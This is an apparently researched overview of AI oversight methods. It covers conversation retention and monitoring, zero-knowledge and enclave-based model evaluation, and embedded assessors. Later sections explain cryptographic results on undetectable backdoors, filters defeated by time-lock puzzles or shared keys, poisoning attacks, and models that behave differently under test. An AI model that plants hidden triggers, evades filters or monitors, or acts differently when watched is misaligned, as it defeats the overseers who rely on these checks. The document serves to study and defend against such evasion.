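Clio also uncovered coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. However, when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off two of the main privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The private version might have revealed that a large spam network existed, but Anthropic could not have used it to find the accounts.

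Even without those protections, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also leaves out organizations with zero-retention agreements.

Clio's privacy protections may also be weaker than its own tests suggest. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August it reported that outside auditors had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not consider an attacker like theirs. They argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

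Differential privacy could formally guarantee privacy, but it would limit how much the summaries can help with safety. A summary that reliably exposed a lone user planning an attack would violate the guarantee, because it would depend on one person's conversations.

### Keeping conversations for a month

Anthropic keeps the text of conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, then deletes it unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out this rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026. Customers with zero-retention agreements had to switch retention on wherever they wanted to use these models, but could keep zero retention elsewhere. Automated systems examine the stored text, and by default no employee can read it. If the systems flag something, one of a small number of approved reviewers may look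 at it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. *Access Transparency* describes a signed version of this log that eligible customers can verify themselves.

This arrangement detects the most misuse of those discussed here. Reviewers can clear false flags, and automated systems can compare conversations across accounts and weeks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is the company's own account and does not show how many of the attacks a system like OpenAI's would have caught.

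Stored conversations also let a company recover from its own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. During that time, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges. After Anthropic discovered the error, it used a newer model to check the stored transcripts, and ai.rud.is reports that the check found no evidence of concerning misuse. Anthropic could not have done this without stored text, and keeping the text for only 30 days would not have helped much because the gap lasted eleven months.

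### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

Anthropic still retains data from its most capable models for thirty days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to this rule, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November 2026. Many businesses objected to the rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports complaints that it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

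Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the stored conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of these conversations and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now needs staff to review the alerts. At the error rate in the example above, a bank with a million conversations a month would have to review about 1,000 false flags a month.

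Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and can withdraw the offer, but it says in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient. For these customers, it has temporarily accepted monitoring that it considers too weak, presumably because established businesses are less likely to be attackers.

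OpenAI took the opposite position in public and promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. But under its developer terms, it can deny particular customers zero retention on particular models after notifying them in writing. It can then keep their conversations in encrypted form without human review, or let its staff read the text that its classifiers flag if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Even under zero retention, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has people review them.

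| Company | Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Default for the most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic | Temporary zero retention | Nobody | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI | Default for developers | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
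| OpenAI | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI | Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI | Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

These exemptions are for businesses. Anthropic keeps conversations from its consumer plans, and Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to free or paid personal ChatGPT accounts. Someone who uses a personal account to ask a chatbot about a divorce therefore has less protection than a bank with an exemption.

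The two companies now have very similar plans. Both accept that they need to look across conversations, and both offer to leave the text with the customer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, objects that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". The scanning software has to read the text wherever the customer stores it, and the company that wrote it decides what counts as unsafe. Running the software in an enclave would let customers verify which program reads their conversations, but they would still need to know what it looks for.

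### Who bears the cost

The strongest safety argument for keeping conversations is that the most serious misuse takes time. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would probably need many conversations over several weeks, and any one of them might look like ordinary research. Public evidence from the newest models is still thin. Anthropic's September misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one of its cases involve less capable models. In the exception, a company copied a Mythos-class model's answers. The lack of other cases may mean the safeguards on the newest models work, but attackers had had only a few months to try them, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it found.

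One reason to keep conversations private is that people who think a stranger may read their words may not ask about an addiction or their employer's fraud. This harm is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record. Stored conversations can also attract hackers and curious employees. Access logs help a company catch employees who read more than they should, but only after they have done so.

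Courts can reach stored conversations too. During the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep chat logs that were due for deletion, even if users had erased them. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

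Retention can also hinder testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. An evaluator with secret questions about biological weapons would have at least as much reason to refuse, and might agree to test only inside an enclave that hides the questions from the developer.

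## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

An evaluator with secret questions about biological weapons can test an open-weight model on its own computers. Closed models are harder to test because developers seldom let the weights leave their systems. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), developers may even need to keep the weights from some of their own staff. Regulators and customers want to know whether a particular model got a particular score. The developer could give them a zero-knowledge proof, run the test with them in a secure enclave, or admit outside assessors under a contract.

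### How showing the questions spoils a test

Even if a developer promises not to store the questions an evaluator sends through an API, a copy can remain in a log and accidentally end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which contamination inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

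If the requests in a safety test leak, the test can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the developer trains it to refuse 500 of those exact requests, the measured rate falls to about 10%, but the model is as likely as before to give a harmful answer when a request is worded differently.

Developers can also raise their score on a test without training on it. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that one leading developer had tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the top scorer. If 27 versions would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and their scores varied independently, the best of them would score about 76% on a test of 200 questions. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. The evaluator also has to limit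 how many versions a developer may submit, or at least publish how many were submitted.

### From weights to a proof

A tiny model can show how a zero-knowledge proof works. It has two secret weights, 3 and −2. It multiplies the first input by the first weight and the second input by the second, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs are 4 and 5, the products are 12 and −10, so the output is 2.

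The developer begins by publishing a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. A hash of the weights and a long random number works because nobody can work backwards from the hash and the developer can't find other weights that fit it. Proof systems usually need commitments that also allow some arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Pedersen commitments, which anyone can add together. Someone who has the commitments to 12 and −10 can calculate a commitment to their sum without learning any of the numbers.

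Next, the developer turns the model's calculation into equations, called constraints. For the tiny model, they are

a = w<sub>1</sub> × 4, b = w<sub>2</sub> × 5, s = a + b.

Replacing a negative total with zero is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the developer shows that the pair of s and the output appears in a public table of correct pairs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique, known as a lookup argument. The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the developer must also round the weights. A model with 13 billion weights that reads 512 tokens performs about 7 trillion multiplications, and the constraints must cover all of them.

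Letting the verifier check each equation would reveal the weights, so the proof checks a random combination of all the equations. Suppose the developer has overstated one product by 1 and understated another by 1. These errors cancel in a plain total. But if the verifier picks a random number r and multiplies the first error by r and the second by r², the total is r − r², which is zero only when r is 0 or 1. With n equations, at most n values of r can make the errors cancel. Real systems choose r from about 10<sup>76</sup> values, so even with 7 trillion equations, a false calculation has less than a one in 10<sup>63</sup> chance of passing this check.

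The developer must commit to every intermediate result before learning r, or it could choose errors that cancel. In practice, the software calculates r from a hash of the commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to be online. The commitments let the verifier check the combined total without seeing the numbers that went into it, and random masking values stop the total from revealing anything about them.

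An auditor can verify the proof without seeing any part of the model, using only the commitment, the question and the claimed result. In Liang and colleagues' system, this takes less than half a second on an ordinary processor.

### What a proof of an answer costs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. Liang and colleagues report that proving a run on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. More than half of the proving time for the smaller models is spent on softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

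The 131-second figure adds up benchmarks of separate parts of the calculation, run on artificial data with the right dimensions. A complete proof for a real model might take longer. The figure also leaves out the commitment to the weights, which takes about half an hour for a model of that size, although the developer has to make it only once. At 131 seconds per question, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would take about 36 hours on one graphics card.

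*NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work at once and shorten the wait for a proof. But the strongest current models are much larger than any in these experiments, and they may write thousands of tokens before answering. Bicakci judged in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) that proofs still took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights.

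The lightweight alternative to zkLLM commits to all the values in a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. However, the revealed values include some of the model's weights, and checking one path can miss an error elsewhere.

These savings would not keep the auditor's questions secret. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor first chooses what to measure and what result counts as a pass, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then sends the test text. The developer can't adjust the model to fit the test, but it learns the questions, so the auditor needs new ones next time. The protocol is therefore poorly suited to questions that are expensive to write or dangerous to disclose. It is also limited to measuring the probability the model assigns to a given text, so an auditor could use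 it to check how likely a particular refusal is, but not to explore what the model would write over a long conversation.

### Proofs about training

Developers also make claims about training, for example that they removed hazardous documents or used DP-SGD with a certain epsilon. To prove such a claim, a developer would commit to the dataset and show that a declared training program turns it into the committed weights. The constraints then have to cover the model's predictions, gradients and weight updates at every training step.

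The table combines the results above with figures that Liang and colleagues collected from earlier papers on training.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One run of the model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |
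| Kaizen | One training step | Image network, 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image network, 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with DP-SGD | Simple classifier, 41,000 | 100 h | 100 h |

Proving VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps would take about 2.8 years at the speed Kaizen reached on a network roughly one-hundredth the size. Confidential-DPproof could rule out errors such as missing noise, but it took about 100 hours for a classifier with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay connected throughout.

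The name zkLLMPoT refers to "proof of training", but the system proves only how the finished model performs, which takes less computation than proving how it was trained. A developer could pass its test with a model trained on entirely different data, or one copied from a competitor.

Outsiders can also examine training data without a proof. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how the nonprofit used its PySyft software to run a custom check for harmful text on a private dataset held by the research group EleutherAI. Such a check can show what is in a dataset, but not that a particular model trained on that dataset and nothing else.

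### Reward models and claims of alignment

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. A developer might therefore want to prove that a particular reward model gave a particular score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, November 2026) produced such proofs for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The proofs took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check.

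The researchers showed that a proof of the calculation alone is not enough. They added a record of the request, the model and the settings to an ordinary proof, then altered the record in six ways. The proof remained valid every time, so a dishonest company could have attached a genuine score to the wrong request. Their own system, which ties the proof to these details, rejected every altered record.

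Proving every score would be too slow for a whole training run. A million scores at 49.8 seconds each would take about 19 months on the same equipment, so an auditor could check only a sample. Rounding also changes some results. The provable version agreed with the original reward model in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers.

Such a proof only weakly supports a claim that a model is aligned. Liao and colleagues say that they do not prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If it gives high scores to answers that merely sound honest, each score can still have a valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the developer used the scores in training, or what the chatbot learned from them.

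### Testing inside an enclave

A model can run in an enclave at close to its normal speed while the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure that also lets users check whether the model they are talking to is the one an auditor tested. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When a user later asks a question, another enclave checks the model's hash against the log before loading the model, and it signs each answer.

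Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves could not use graphics cards, and they had limited memory, which forced the researchers to compress the weights to 4 bits. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarization test, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score (%) |
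|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit weights | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6 |
| No enclave, graphics card, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as graphics cards. Their prices match the first ratio, but 21.7 is the ratio between ordinary processors and graphics cards without any enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics card, and most of that gap comes from running without a graphics card rather than from the enclave itself.

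Compression is a more lasting problem. The procedure lets a developer have a compressed copy tested and then deploy the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from it. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, though its shorter context may explain part of the gap. A similar drop on a test of hazardous knowledge would make the deployed model look safer than it is.

The two sides could also repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break every enclave to forge the score, but could still steal the weights or the questions by breaking only one.

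### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2 in a trial that used only five questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the joint session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and the participants spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code.

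In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Google could not see the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered cyberattacks, self-harm, weapons and other subjects, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of harmful content with its own prompts.

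Both sides in such a test may also have secret code, because the developer's program can reveal how the model works and the evaluator's can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Yet each side has to know that the other's code won't copy anything out of the enclave. PySyft lets either side hide part of its code if the software can confirm that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like add or multiply arrays of numbers, and none can send data anywhere.

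Google could not fully meet this standard. Its code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and confirm that its fingerprint matched, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

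Google therefore supplied the model, the data centre and the service that verified the enclave. The TEE.fail attack on the same Intel technology needed only physical access, so Trask and colleagues overstate the protection when they say that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break it. Google had little reason to attack its own trial, but an evaluator whose test might stop the release of a valuable model should insist on a data centre that the developer does not control.

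The technical report on the trial gives no scores, so it is evidence that the procedure works for a commercial model, but not that Gemini is safe. NIST is also working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, which may inform voluntary standards.

But Flash Lite fitted on one graphics card. The largest models have trillions of weights and need many cards, so the enclave has to cover all of them and encrypt the traffic between them. The team that ran the 2024 trial warned that even the timing of that traffic might reveal something about a model's design.

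### What a verified score leaves open

In their January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that enclave tests had so far covered only small systems outside commercial use. The Gemini trial has partly addressed this concern, but their other concerns go beyond model size.

A valid proof of a model's test score doesn't show that the test is good. For example, a model could pass a hazard test only because unlearning has suppressed its knowledge, and the proof of its score would still be valid. Bicakci makes the same point about attestation, which shows that the declared model processed the declared input but not that its decision was good.

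A verified test score also doesn't show which model the public is using. Schnabl and colleagues' signed answers would show this, but only if the company ran its whole service in enclaves. Random checks are less demanding. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that records every answer in a chain of hashes and produces full proofs for a random sample. The company must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, an auditor who checked 500 random requests would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of them. At zkLLM's speed, those 500 proofs would take about 54 hours.

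The same model can behave differently when someone is testing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that reduced emissions under test conditions. A proof that the tested cars and the cars on the road ran identical software would have been true, even though the cars emitted more on the road. Language models may also recognize a test, and keeping the test questions secret helps only if the questions look like ordinary requests.

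Evaluators often need more than answers and scores. Brundage and colleagues say that greater assurance will probably require access to a model's activations and output probabilities, or permission to fine-tune it. To learn how harmful misuse could be, an auditor needs a version without safeguards. In principle, both sides could approve an enclave program that does any of this. But an evaluator who sees a strange answer will want to try something new, and both sides would have to approve each new program. A zero-knowledge proof is even less flexible, because the developer has to turn each new kind of test into constraints.

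### Assessors inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gained deeper access by agreement. In an exercise METR (2026) described in March, one of its staff worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

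The terms on which an evaluator gets access to a model can limit what the public learns. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR also warned that the result of its software tests depended heavily on its own judgement, which readers could not have learned from a signed score alone.

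More recent agreements give assessors more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees have, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

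| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | What the evaluator can examine | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through an API | The developer | The model's answers | The developer, not to train on the questions or substitute another model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer, after it commits to the weights | The proved result | The cryptography, and the auditor's choice of test |
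| Enclave | Only the evaluator | Whatever both sides approve | The chip makers, the data centre and whoever inspected the code |
| Embedded assessors | The developer, if the test runs on its systems | Models, documents and staff, within the agreed scope | The assessors, and the developer's openness with them |

Embedded assessors can investigate things nobody thought to include in a test, but outsiders have to trust what they report. The assessors may also hesitate to criticize a company that controls their future access. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem even for auditors whose pay does not depend on the result.

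Cryptography could make parts of these agreements easier to check. If the company committed to the weights of the model that assessors examined, users could later confirm that their answers came from the same model. Assessors could publish a hash of their full report before the company redacted it, so a regulator who later obtained the original could check that nobody had changed it. Assessors could also run their most sensitive questions in an enclave, since working inside the company does not hide those questions from its servers.

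Such a proof would do much less to show that the assessors had seen everything. Brundage and colleagues call this the problem of completeness and note that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A proof about one model would also remain valid if the company secretly trained a second. To find such a model, Brundage and colleagues propose accounting for the company's computing power and paying rewards to whistleblowers.

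## What cryptographic theorems say safety tests and filters cannot do

An assessor who can examine every weight of a model may still be unable to tell whether its developer planted a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved this for some simple kinds of model, along with related limits on the filters that screen prompts and answers. Like encryption, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

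### How a hard problem limits a test

Suppose an auditor has a test that flags 50% of backdoored models and only 1% of clean ones. Anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart. If doing so would mean solving a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, the test cannot exist.

Cryptographers call two collections of objects computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model]|

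is negligible, meaning too small to be useful even after many attempts. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n³, in the size n of the problem. A test that flags 1% of clean models would then flag about 1% of backdoored ones too, however clever its design.

The proof shows how to turn any successful test into a solution to the hard problem. It does not prove that the problem is hard. People believe it is hard mainly because many experts have tried to solve it and failed.

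### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell approvals, so it needs a classifier that judges ordinary applications correctly but approves any application after a tiny change that only the company knows how to make, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

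Their most general theorem covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The company's tiny change works like a signature. Finding even one application on which the backdoored and clean classifiers disagree would be as hard for the bank as forging a signature. Random testing therefore finds nothing, and someone who has seen several altered applications still can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can survive further training.

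This theorem covers only a tester who sends inputs and reads the outputs. The bank might do better by examining the weights, but the researchers prove that for two simple kinds of model, even the weights and the training data do not help. In those cases, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. No efficient test can distinguish the altered numbers from truly random ones.

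The proof for random Fourier feature models assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions) are hard. The proof for neural networks with a single hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people.

The same theorems limit tests of robustness. A classifier may look exactly like one that withstands every small change to the input, even though someone with the key can fool it on every input.

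### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually screen prompts with a classifier that uses much less computing than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no such filter can protect every possible model. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve, the filter spends one second on each prompt and the model spends a minute. The filter cannot tell a harmful request locked inside the puzzle from an innocent prompt, but the model has time to solve the puzzle and comply.

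Giving the filter more time does not always help. If the model and a malicious user share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can recognize the user's prompts. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. With public-key encryption, the user doesn't need a secret. But both results require a model that cooperates with malicious users, for example because someone built it to.

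Filters on answers have more information than filters on prompts, since they receive both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter that runs for longer than the model will miss some harmful answers if the harm itself is hard to recognize. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They agree that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognize.

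A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy any hidden instructions. The paper connects this defense to watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive it too.

### How far the theorems reach

Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every efficient filter, which leaves open whether a good filter can guard a particular model. Their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe goes further than this proof. They concede that their models behave in a contrived way, but note that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That theft is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, though it doesn't show how likely a similar attack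 on a chatbot is.

Some of the theorems' conditions hold for commercial chatbots. The filter normally uses far less compute than the model, and nobody understands the model well enough to rule out strange behaviour. Other conditions depend partly on the developer's choices. The main theorem assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals, but a company can let its classifier use the model's activations. The theorem also assumes that the model solves the puzzle without writing out the solution. Language models often write out their reasoning, and a filter on that text could detect the request once the model had solved the puzzle. Even if the filter on prompts fails, a filter on answers could still recognize a recipe for a toxin unless the model disguises the answer too.

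The backdoor theorems assume a dishonest trainer, who could be a stranger whose weights someone downloads or a rogue employee at a company that trains its own models. The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from an inspector with full access to the weights apply to much simpler models than today's chatbots. But in 2024, Draguns and colleagues hid a cryptographic trigger in a language model by writing it directly into the weights.

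*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant poisoned text is much more restricted. If the attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognizing triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn, because the model could not learn it either.

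Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The 250-document attack described earlier therefore does not create a cryptographically hidden backdoor, at least if it works only through labels in this way. However, the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have.

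All these theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't be used to estimate how many hours an auditor would need for a model of a given size. Ordinary tests are still worth running because they could catch a careless attacker.

### Defences that do not need detection

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a contractor supplies a program that should multiply its input by a fixed number, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The user doesn't know that the number is 3. The program is right on every input except 42, where the contractor has planted a wrong answer.

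To get the answer for 42, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks about 17 and about 42 + 17 = 59. The program gives 51 and 77, and the difference is 26. This is correct, since 3 × 42 = 126 wraps around to 26, and the user got it without asking about 42. Only two of the 100 possible random numbers, 0 and 42, would have led to the planted answer. Taking the majority answer over several tries makes an error even less likely.

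*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea and proves that it can work even against undetectable backdoors. The method needs no access to the weights, but it depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for judging whether a request is dangerous or choosing what a chatbot should say next.

Adding random noise to each input, as some of the certificates described earlier do, may also destroy the tiny change that activates the backdoor. But according to the 2022 backdoor paper, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. In the worst case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would make the classifier useless.

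*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognize a backdoor trigger as it arrives. In its version of the problem, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick a convenient one. If computing time is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on time, defense is easier than learning for some classes, but it is impossible for classes that contain obfuscated programs, which run normally while concealing how they work. Large neural networks can probably represent such programs in principle, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything like one without deliberate effort.

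The bank could also demand a proof that training followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs are still far too slow for large models, and they would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the backdoors that are hardest to detect change only those numbers. The bank could supply the numbers itself, or several parties could generate them together. But if the bank hired the company for its expertise, the bank may have no procedure of its own to hold the company to.

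### What fell in 2026

In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a well-known assumption about hard problems. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. ETH held that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs about

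2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

steps, which eventually falls below 2<sup>cn</sup> for every c.

The improvement is tiny at realistic sizes. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables falls only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use.

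None of the theorems on backdoors and filters assumes ETH. They assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial time. They would all fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP remains open, and Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he does not expect AI to settle it soon.

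Lattice problems were affected more directly. The main one is learning with errors (LWE), in which the attacker sees many slightly wrong equations about a secret list of numbers. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. In unstructured LWE, the coefficients of every equation are independent and random. Structured versions, such as Ring-LWE, reuse coefficients in a regular pattern, which makes encryption faster but gives attackers something to exploit.

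The expected security of Ring-LWE fell somewhat in November. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer's direction, uses the method behind the ETH refutation to derive a slightly faster attack on some versions of Ring-LWE. The attack would beat existing ones only at astronomically large problem sizes.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a more surprising result, an attack on structured lattices that would run on a quantum computer. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed it. The attack takes about n<sup>O(log n)</sup> steps for a structured lattice of degree n, where n is the length of the lattice's repeating pattern. This is far fewer than 2<sup>cn</sup> steps once n is large enough.

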